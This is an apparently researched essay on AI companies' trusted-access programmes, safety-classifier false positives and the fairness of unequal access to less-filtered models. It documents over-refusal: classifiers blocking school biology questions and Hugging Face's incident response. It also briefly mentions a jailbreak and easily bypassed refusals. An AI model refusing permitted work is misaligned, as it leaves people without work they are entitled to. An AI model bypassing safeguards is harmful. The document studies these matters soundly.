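A hospital's research laboratory couldn't use the approval given to the hospital's security team, because Anthropic's security programme leaves its biology safeguards in place. OpenAI also takes separate applications for biology.

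As of 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations access to OpenAI's main models for legitimate life sciences work. Approved uses can include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, laboratory support and supervised teaching. Organisations may use this access only for the activities in their approved application, and the research must fit their mission. For example, a children's hospital that studies inherited diseases would have a natural case, but an advertising agency asking about viruses would not.

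OpenAI pays particular attention to employees who might misuse the access. On its form, it asks organisations to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, regularly review who has access, and run background checks where appropriate. They also confirm that they separate duties so that no one person has too much control, and that they have named someone to watch for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can end the access without a refund, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that broke the terms. A two-person biotechnology company would struggle to separate duties, however careful its founders were, while a university has administrators who can handle these requirements.

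OpenAI's earlier scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was open to fewer applicants. In June 2026, it was limited to selected institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI, and they had to request an application from their account representative. The September form accepts applicants that do not have an OpenAI account yet. Under the earlier scheme, approved customers could get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocked help with weapons. It is unclear whether the newer scheme has replaced the older one. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, a model for advanced life sciences research.

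Anthropic opened its most capable models to biologists later than to security teams. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced up to $50,000 in credits per project, for which any researcher could apply. But biologists and chemists could use the credits only on the less capable Opus models, because Fable, Anthropic's best public model, still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development.

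At the time, Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, although Anthropic still described the model as available to vetted organisations. It may therefore be harder for a biologist working alone to get access than for a bug hunter working alone.

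How much a laboratory gains from approval depends on its subject. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Approval would have made almost no difference to the overall score, but it matters much more to a laboratory that asks about viruses or toxins every day.

### Cloud services and adult content

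Organisations that use AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft must still pass the developer's checks. For example, a hospital that runs Claude on Microsoft's service must link its account to Anthropic and prove that it controls the account before it can apply to the security programme. If Anthropic approves the application, Mythos becomes available on cloud services about five business days later.

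The choice of provider can also limit what a customer gets. In early December, Anthropic's programme was open on Amazon's Bedrock service only to organisations with a data retention exemption, because Bedrock didn't yet support human review of automated safety alerts. OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock, but the models it listed there in late November, GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red, were older than the best it offered directly.

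Cloud providers have long let customers loosen more general content filters. In 2025, businesses using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure could adjust how strictly the service filtered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Google let developers using Gemini through its programming interface relax similar filters themselves, but kept some blocks in place, including those for child safety. A crime novelist's publisher might need this kind of setting, but it wouldn't help a malware analyst much because these filters cover different material.

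For sexual content, companies have considered proof of age sufficient. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, but the company later postponed the change. The plan required users to prove their age but not a profession or purpose. Daybreak also excludes anyone under 18, but it has other conditions too. The difference makes sense because erotica mainly concerns the person who asks for it, while a working exploit can harm strangers.

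### What the rules select for

Most of the requirements each guard against a particular kind of misuse. Identity checks make it harder to apply under a false name. Security keys and short-lived API keys protect against criminals who steal an approved customer's account. Background checks and access reviews guard against dishonest employees, and bans on resale stop customers from passing their access on.

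None of this shows what an applicant intends. A criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible description of security work might well pass the check for Defense Access. The companies would then depend on monitoring to notice the misuse and on knowing the person's name to deter it. Knowing the name is a reasonable way to discourage someone with a reputation to lose, but it would do less to deter someone the police can't reach.

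In practice, the rules favour people who have official documents and a paid plan and live in a supported location. The higher tiers also favour registered organisations with certificates and a public record. A self-taught tester who has never taken an exam or published a discovery may be as trustworthy as a certified one, but has less to show a reviewer. OpenAI's minimum age also excludes 17-year-olds who find flaws legally, whatever their record.

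The rules also favour organisations with administrative staff. Someone has to complete the business check, configure the logins, replace the keys and decide which colleagues get access. If a customer exceeds its number of approved users in Console, Anthropic's interface for developers, all of the customer's workspaces lose the special access until it corrects the number. A bank can assign a team to these tasks, but in a small charity they probably fall to the same person who should be investigating the suspicious file.

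Applicants must be willing to be monitored, which is perhaps the least obvious requirement. Anthropic offers its exemptions from data retention to organisations, so an independent researcher who has promised confidentiality to a source may have to choose between keeping that promise strictly and using the programme. Large customers also give up some privacy, but they can discuss the terms with their account managers.

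### When an application fails

Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and the company recommends this mainly if they have stronger evidence. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier than they wanted get that tier while the review continues. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

OpenAI gives individuals fewer ways to contest a decision. It sometimes lets applicants try verification again, but its support staff can't overrule a denial or explain which check the applicant failed. Withholding the reason is a sensible precaution against people who want to learn how to cheat the checks, but it also leaves honest applicants with no idea what to correct.

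In August 2026, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. One user who posted in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, had been approved for more than a month before the fault. When rechecked afterwards, they were ruled ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't change the result.

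In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reported having had access since April through a work account. OpenAI had begun to require individuals to use a security setting that isn't available on employer-managed accounts. Support suggested a personal account, so the user opened one and completed the identity check, but received a message saying that OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. These reports come from the users themselves, and a few forum posts can't establish how often such problems occur. But OpenAI has confirmed the August fault, and its rules exclude employer-managed accounts from the individual route. A security worker with such an account needs their employer to apply.

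## Who bears the cost of mistaken refusals?

People without special access get the public filters, which block some harmless requests by design. These refusals mainly hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's, such as malware analysts and virologists. There is weaker evidence that refusals also depend on a user's race, education or language, and much of it comes from small, older open-weight models.

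### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

A classifier scores how dangerous each request looks, and the company chooses the score at which to block. If the company lowers that threshold, it blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones that look similar.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the company is choosing between two settings.

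| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Harmless share of all blocked requests | About 92% | About 99% |

The looser setting blocks only one in 1,000 harmless requests, but harmless requests are so much more common that it still blocks about 11 of them for every dangerous request it stops. The stricter setting stops nine more dangerous requests but also blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. That might be justified if a dangerous request could help someone start an epidemic, but not if it would only produce a clumsy phishing email.

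Anthropic chose a strict safety margin for Fable 5. It says a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It divides security work into four categories. It blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and bug hunting, because it can't yet limit this work to people it knows are acting legitimately. It would rather allow most "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of it as a precaution. It doesn't intend to block benign uses, such as debugging, but the safety margin blocks some of them.

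These categories affect what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines false positives as blocked uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. If Fable 5 won't help a bug hunter write an exploit for a program they have permission to attack, it has refused a legitimate request, but the block is correct under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic can therefore report far fewer false positives without the bug hunter noticing any difference.

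### How Fable 5's filters changed

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Biology requests are also hard to filter precisely. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with similar research could look much like one for help with a poison.

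At the end of June, Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity filter to block the jailbreak that led to the US export order after Amazon's researchers reported it. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Blocking a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor therefore also inconvenienced programmers with no interest in hacking.

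On 7 August, Anthropic released a new biology classifier after rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If so, the company made the filter more accurate instead of simply accepting more risk. However, it published no figures for how many dangerous requests each version missed.

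MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1 in September. A user whom the filter had wrongly interrupted ten times a week would then expect about four interruptions. Axios reported an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions at the same launch, but that figure probably refers to the August change, since Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

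The new cybersecurity filter still blocked more defensive work than the one on Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. To compare the filters, Anthropic took security-related conversations from two older models and had an AI system pick out the purely defensive ones. That sample can't include people who had already given up on using Claude for security work.

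### Blocked exam questions

A small independent study from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard set of exams, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
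| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about why infrared light is useful for studying molecules. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

The overall rate of 36% doesn't describe ordinary use, because half the questions came from biology, chemistry, medicine and virology. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. But the biology result is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it blocked almost everything in that field. The August update would probably have lowered the rate considerably.

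Nearly all of these refusals must have come from the classifiers, because the model itself seldom refuses harmless questions. Anthropic tested its models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects with the production classifiers off. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the programming interface and 0.59% in the Claude app, while Fable 5.1 refused 0% and 0.34%. These figures are accurate for the model alone, but we can infer little from them about how often a biology student using the finished product would have got an answer in June.

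### Security workers and biologists

Some security workers ran into the filters before Fable 5 existed. In April 2026, security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Helton recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) that the tool blocked the request and suggested either applying to Anthropic's verification programme or switching to an older model. Helton applied, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later.

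Similar complaints followed Fable 5's launch. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, found that the system rerouted routine incident response and forensic tasks (CSO Online, 2026). Another practitioner told SecurityBrief that the system often sent requests to Opus 4.8 because of ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for publicly catalogued flaws.

That practitioner found that interruptions were far more frequent than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" they attributed to Anthropic. But Anthropic's figure is the share of sessions, across all customers, in which a safeguard triggers, rightly or wrongly, so both accounts can be accurate.

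A few complaints can't show how often refusals disrupt legitimate security work, and people who had no trouble had little reason to contact a journalist. But the complaints are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it blocks a large fraction of low-risk security requests. The best evidence about biologists also comes from Anthropic, which said in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

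### The defenders at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is from Hugging Face. In July 2026, its staff turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after hosted models blocked their investigation of a break-in. They needed to use a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder's AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. With GLM-5.2, they finished in hours work that would normally take days.

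Hugging Face didn't name the hosted models in its original disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), it identified them in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they "refused a large part of that work". This suggests the models did some of the analysis, which retellings often leave out.

The refusals seem to have been mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. Its list of benign uses, published earlier that month, includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart. The tighter filter may have contributed, since Anthropic had introduced it only about two weeks earlier.

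Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the incident clearly showed how open models make defence easier and so increase safety. He contrasted the closed models that attacked Hugging Face with the open one that helped it. But OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals for an internal test, so the attack is poor evidence about the guardrails on public models. One incident also can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

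Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, advising defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its disclosure gives no estimate of the time lost to refusals. Hugging Face works with open models every day and could switch to one quickly, whereas a small hospital might have had to read the logs by hand.

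### Do refusals depend on who seems to be asking?

Researchers have also tested whether models refuse more when the user appears to belong to a particular group. In a 2024 study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often when the biography described someone who had less education, spoke weaker English or lived outside the United States. Those models are now well out of date, and newer studies have found less consistent results.

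In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user introduced himself as a Black man. When the researchers instead wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, a Singaporean form of English, refusals fell to nearly zero.

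Few people announce their race before asking a question, so the dialect result is probably closer to ordinary use. That result is only partly good for dialect speakers, because they also got more negative content, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

The largest of these studies also suggests that wording affects refusals. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open-weight models 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and simple tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for the Black persona, 12.34% for the white persona and 4.24% for an able-bodied person. Mentioning race probably triggered many of the refusals, since the white persona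 also had a high rate.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 6.12% and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.10%. The refusal rate of Google's models rose instead, from 0.19% or less in the first Gemma generation to 13.18% for Gemma 2 9B, which refused almost nothing when the prompt contained no persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas, though they still found large effects in some models.

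Several of the most striking gaps come from Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked the 8B version to answer a survey about abortion as various women would. It refused for 61.2% of the personas who hadn't finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college education. Some refusals mentioned that the request involved a minor, so the model may have been reacting partly to age. The personas were also characters for the model to play, not users asking for help.

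*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found only a small gap by dialect for the same model, which refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English. Many of these refusals were on the reasonable grounds that the model shouldn't profile or judge a person. The two other models in the study refused almost no prompts.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) compared responses to prompts that differed by nationality. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. The paper also points out that standard bias tests discard refusals before calculating a score, so a model could do well even if it refused one nationality twice as often as another.

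Language made little difference to refusal rates in the newest models tested on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four hosted models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all the languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Refusals can also depend on which group a request mentions. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Llama 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused most often when a request named Jews or Muslims, and least often when it named Taoists. This might affect people who ask about their own community, but the study varied the group in the request, not the user.

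Some models have treated groups unequally, but others in the same tests refused almost nobody. None of these studies tested Fable 5 with its classifiers, which caused most of the mistaken refusals described above. Those classifiers could treat groups unequally even if the model didn't.

### How much fallback and verification help

Anthropic has a reasonable defence of its approach. Most sessions don't trigger a safeguard, and when one does, the user normally still gets an answer from another capable model. People who need more access can apply for verification. A biologist could also keep using the older models, while the broad filters let everyone else use Fable 5 sooner.

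Opus 4.8 answered every exam question that Fable 5 blocked, so a student whose question fell back to the weaker model would probably have lost very little. However, the independent test ran in Claude Code, where blocked questions produced an error message and no answer. Such an error can halt a long automated task. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of 480 people, found that outright refusals gave users a much worse impression than full answers. That is a reason to avoid flat refusals, though the study measured people's opinions and not the work they lost.

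Specialists benefit less from fallback to another model. Anthropic sends virology requests to a weaker model because that model is less able to help with them, so a virologist gets worse answers. Hugging Face had trouble with Opus as well as Fable, so an automatic switch between the two wouldn't have solved its problem.

A company can't wait a few days for verification during a break-in the way Helton could. A month after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the verification programme, which has since added a tier for incident response.

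Companies publish few figures on mistaken refusals by group, so it is hard to check whether some groups face more of them than others. Anthropic tests harmless requests in seven languages but combines the results into one refusal rate, so Hindi speakers can't tell whether they get more refusals than English speakers. The company already analyses samples of real conversations with a method meant to protect users' privacy. It could probably use the same method to report how often requests are blocked in each language, though users' professions would be harder to identify.

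## What would fairness in access to unfiltered AI require?

Some people object to refusals mainly because the company would answer the same request from somebody else. For example, the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that only organisations such as the US government could use Anthropic's Mythos model before the company released Fable 5. These people think it is unfair to withhold an uncensored model from the public when insiders have one.

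People who call for fair access to unfiltered AI may want identical rules for everyone, a fair chance to qualify for special access, a model good enough for their work, or an adult's freedom to look things up. A company could meet one of these demands and still fail to meet another.

### What the complaint assumes

The complaint depends on five premises:

- Insiders have a model that refuses nothing, or almost nothing.
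- Members of the public can't get it.
- They are worse off without it.
- No relevant difference between insiders and the public justifies treating them differently.
- The right remedy is to give the public the same model.

Few insiders have a model that refuses nothing. Even Mythos refuses most plainly malicious requests. Helpful-only models come closer, but companies rarely let outsiders use them.

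The public also has more access than the complaint suggests. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's lowest security tier, which includes Mythos, and anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose refusals are easy to bypass. The complaint is more accurate in biology, where the companies deal mainly with organisations.

Most people lose little by not having Mythos, because they seldom run into Fable's filters, but a virologist or a penetration tester may lose a lot. Some people without access benefit, because the approved organisations repair software that everyone uses. So the people with a grievance are mostly unapproved specialists, who are a small part of the public.

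The premise about relevant differences matters most, because unequal treatment isn't always unfair. A hospital that lets pharmacists into its drug storeroom but keeps visitors out wrongs nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a view in which equality is the default and giving some people more than others requires a moral reason (*Equality or Priority?*, 1995).

What counts as a good reason depends on why the company refuses requests. If it wants to prevent crime, it can reasonably consider facts that make misuse less likely or easier to catch, such as a confirmed identity, permission to test a system, or an account that the company monitors. The size of a customer's bill and a friendship with the company's managers have no such connection to crime.

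This test gives mixed results for the companies' own staff. Evaluators need helpful-only models for their tests, but that doesn't explain why their colleagues should use a less restricted model to develop drugs, as Anthropic's protein designers did with Mythos 5. Anthropic could answer that it knows its employees and monitors their work, but a university laboratory can also identify its staff and accept monitoring. A laboratory that meets the same conditions and still has no way to apply for access has a justified complaint. Biologists were in roughly that position in June 2026, although Anthropic had opened an application route for their organisations by November.

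A company might reply that it owes nobody a share of something it built. Parfit mentions a similar argument from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that most goods already belong to someone and so aren't waiting to be distributed. Ownership gives a company wide freedom over whether to release a model, but less over how to choose among customers, since most people would object to a shop that turned customers away because of their religion.

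Even if the present arrangement were unfair, giving everyone Mythos would be only one remedy. Anthropic could also make approval easier, improve the public filters, or withdraw Mythos entirely.

### The same rules for everyone

The case for identical rules is that they leave no room for favouritism. Employees who decide which customers to trust can make mistakes or favour existing business partners, and outsiders can rarely check their decisions. Parfit similarly argues that if officials could easily divide publicly owned goods equally but hand out unequal shares, others may rightly suspect partiality.

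However, a company could satisfy this demand by giving nobody the restricted version. Suppose ten security teams each get a benefit of 8 from the restricted version and 90 other customers each get 5 from the public one, for a total of 530. If the company withdraws the restricted version, everyone gets 5 and the total falls to 500. If the teams then find fewer flaws in software that everyone uses, each customer's benefit might drop to 4, for a total of 400. All customers would then have equal access but be worse off than before.

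Parfit named this problem the Levelling Down Objection in a 1991 lecture. He aimed it at telic egalitarians, his term for people who think inequality is bad in itself. Their view implies that blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one way, by removing an inequality, even though it would not help people who are already blind. Many people find this implication absurd.

Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they would agree that the company should not withdraw the restricted version. Parfit doesn't think this answers the objection that levelling down is in no respect an improvement. Parfit (2012) later explains that a moral theory can imply sensible verdicts overall and still be wrong about what makes an outcome better.

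Larry Temkin, another philosopher, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He traces the objection's appeal to the assumption that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Many people reject that assumption in other cases. For example, they think it is bad when cruel people prosper and kind people suffer, even if making the cruel people miserable would help nobody.

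Levelling down can also help people with less when a good is positional, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. Bug hunters usually have to report a flaw first to earn the reward. Rivals with a stronger model will often report flaws first, so withdrawing that model could restore some of the other bug hunters' income. But users of the faulty software would wait longer for repairs. The case for levelling down would be stronger for a tool that benefits only its owner.

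Parfit says egalitarians can also avoid the objection by holding a deontic view, which is about how we should treat people and doesn't count inequality as bad in itself. On this view, people who have less through no fault of their own may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. An independent researcher could then ask for the same access as a bank's security team without having any reason to want the bank to lose it.

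Under strictly identical rules, a company would have to offer either a filtered version to everyone, including hospitals under attack and its own evaluators, or an unfiltered version to everyone, including criminals. Open-weight models come closest to the unfiltered option, since everyone can download the same file. Many people who ask for "the same rules" probably want equal opportunity instead, meaning that the company applies the same test to every applicant.

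### A fair chance to qualify

Equality of opportunity allows unequal outcomes, provided the wrong factors don't decide who gets what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes a range of versions, the thinnest of which rules out only legal bars, formal exclusion and coercion. A slightly fuller version also requires that people can find out about the opportunity, and that nobody sets up artificial hurdles to keep a group out. US states once used literacy tests as hurdles to voting, along with "grandfather clauses" that allowed people to vote only if their grandfathers had voted. Fuller versions also forbid discrimination by race, sex or religion, or require that the best-qualified applicant succeed.

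This approach lets a company act on relevant differences without choosing favourites. OpenAI endorses something close to it. When it expanded its security programme in April 2026, OpenAI listed "democratized access" among its principles, which it said meant using clear, objective criteria and identity checks. It added that it didn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) said the programme was based on broad access for defenders, which should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". TechInformed reported that OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations in its cybersecurity plan.

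OpenAI's practice falls somewhat short of this. One of its criteria, how much an applicant would help other defenders, is hard to judge objectively, and rejected individuals can't find out which check they failed. In May, OpenAI wrote of "democratizing AI-powered defense" in the announcement that introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview. "Democratizing" suggests wider access than a limited preview provides, though there may have been good reasons to start small.

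The encyclopedia also separates competitive opportunities, such as a job that only one applicant can get, from non-competitive ones, such as unemployment benefit, which everyone eligible can get. Access to a model that refuses less is mostly non-competitive, because approving one penetration tester doesn't prevent the company from approving another. A company therefore has little reason to rank applicants by how useful or prominent they are. It should set the lowest standard that keeps misuse acceptably rare and admit everyone who meets it. Ranking makes more sense when something is scarce, such as reviewers' time or the computing power to run a new model.

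An open application process can still leave some people with no realistic chance. The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished opportunity from access for this reason. Everyone may be allowed to become a professional athlete, but many people don't have the body for it. A self-taught tester who can't afford a certificate is in a similar position, except that the obstacle is money, not ability. Some philosophers accept selection by qualifications only when everyone has had a comparable chance to gain them. A rule can also exclude people unintentionally. For instance, a security analyst who fled a war without a passport might fail an identity check.

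Companies can reduce these problems by accepting several kinds of proof, as Anthropic already does for testing firms. For individuals, the proof could be a supervised test or a reference from a software maker to which the applicant has reported flaws. A company could also let an approved organisation vouch for a freelancer and take responsibility for their work. OpenAI doesn't let individuals apply for its higher security tier, presumably because it treats membership of an organisation as a sign of accountability. That is reasonable only while the company has no practical way to check individuals.

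Some honest people will still fail. No fair procedure can approve someone whose trustworthiness nobody can check, and refusing them isn't necessarily unjust, but it is if the company could have used a more accurate test at reasonable cost. Under this approach, a company should publish its criteria, explain rejections as far as security allows, let people appeal, and help with costs that have no bearing on trust.

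### Enough for everyone's legitimate needs

A small hospital may not care whether a bank has a better model, as long as its own can analyse the malware on its servers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality matters less than many people think, and that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism.

OpenAI's public arguments about access mostly take this form. Writing as OpenAI's head of policy in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) said everyone should have a "Right to AI", which he compared to electricity and clean water. He added that this "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He meant useful free tools, training, choice between products and government services that use AI. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* repeated the proposal in April 2026,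 and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's view that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models".

Usage limits and cost, as well as refusals, can leave someone without enough access to AI. The writer James O'Malley relies on ChatGPT for work and keeps running out of tokens, the units in which companies measure use (O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*). A researcher who has special access but can't pay for a long investigation is hardly better off than one whose request a filter blocks.

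One difficulty is deciding who should judge whether basic access is enough. OpenAI sells both the basic and the privileged versions, so it benefits if people accept that the basic one will do. Tech Policy Press criticised OpenAI's proposals by pointing out that the company had lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that included a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The same article acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a single state regulating the technology.

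How much AI access counts as enough also changes, which a fixed promise of "useful AI" would not account for. A hospital needs better defences once criminals can download a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the hospital has only last year's public model, with filters that interrupt malware analysis, its access may no longer be enough, even though it hasn't been reduced.

The usual reply is to define sufficiency by what people need to do and to review that definition regularly. A company could ask whether a hospital team has a legitimate, affordable way to work out within a few hours what a piece of malware does. If not, the company can change its filters, approval times or prices. This is easier to check than a general claim that the public has good AI.

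Sufficiency doesn't settle who should come first when a company can't help everyone at once. Parfit considers giving priority to people who are worse off. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with two children, one healthy and one disabled. The family can move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would benefit more than the disabled child would in the city. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, though not necessarily decisive. Suppose a reviewer can approve only one application for unfiltered AI today. A bank with many other tools would use the access to repair 12 flaws, while a small hospital with no alternative would repair 8. The reviewer would choose the bank if only the number of flaws mattered, but might choose the hospital if the worse off had priority.

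Under the sufficiency claim, most people have no right to Mythos. A company would have to reduce mistaken refusals in its public models, keep a fast route for emergencies, and make sure people who need special access can afford to use it. Open-weight models would matter where a hosted model won't work, for example when a clinic isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company.

### How far is this like licensing drugs and explosives?

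Many countries already control dangerous goods by checking who wants them. In the United States, buyers of explosives need a federal licence or permit, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register and have their staff pass a security check. Few people think it unfair that a quarry can buy dynamite and someone who is merely curious can't, because the quarry has a use for it and the rules protect everyone nearby. The same reasoning supports the basic idea of a trusted access programme.

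Prescription drugs suggest another approach. Patients don't need a licence to take morphine, because a doctor decides whether they need it and a pharmacist supplies a limited amount. Similarly, customers of Claude Security and approved testing firms benefit from Mythos without access to the model itself, which helps meet the demand for sufficiency.

The comparison is weaker for information, partly because information is easy to copy. A stick of dynamite can be used only once, but an approved user can post a dangerous answer for millions to read. This is a reason for stricter checks while the information is hard to find, but a reason against them once it is widely available. Requiring identification for facts found in any university library, for example, would inconvenience students and barely slow down a poisoner.

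The comparison with licences for hazardous goods also weakens as a filter gets broader. A licence covers one kind of object, while a model answers questions about almost anything. People without an explosives licence can still read about geology, but Fable 5's early biology filter blocked even school exam questions.

Unlike dynamite, information is also something people need to form opinions, make decisions about their health and judge what their governments do. Most countries don't require a license to read chemistry textbooks, although some readers could misuse what they learn.

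The comparison works better when a model acts as well as explains. An AI agent that breaks into a network is more like a tool than a book, and its user may not need to understand how it works. A company could reasonably explain a type of attack to anyone while letting only approved testers use an agent to carry it out. Unlike licensing offices, companies write their own rules, which raises the separate question of who should decide.

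### An adult's freedom to seek lawful information

Arguments for free speech often concern the audience as well as the speaker. In the encyclopedia entry *Freedom of Speech*, Howard describes one family of theories, which holds that the state insults adults when it decides which messages they may hear, because they have a right to make up their own minds. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed an influential version in 1972. Other theories stress the benefits of information. Joseph Raz, for example, suggests that if we had to choose, we would rather hear everybody else's views than express our own.

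OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used similar language in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), which gives the company's internal slogan as "Treat our adult users like adults" and explains it as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. In his example, ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. When critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, Altman answered that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

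OpenAI indefinitely shelved its planned adult mode in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). A spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults but needed more time (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Users can't enforce a principle like this, and the company can set it aside when it has other priorities.

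Free-speech theories support access to erotica and unpopular opinions better than access to a working exploit, because they are mostly about ideas that might persuade someone, and exploit code works whether or not it persuades anybody. Scanlon himself thought the law could stop an inventor from handing out an easy recipe for nerve gas. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who wrote *On Liberty*, would have allowed people to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but not to shout it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. As Howard explains, Mill accepted much harmful speech as long as there was time for discussion before the harm occurred. That reasoning doesn't extend to a program that is already encrypting a hospital's files, because discussion can't stop it.

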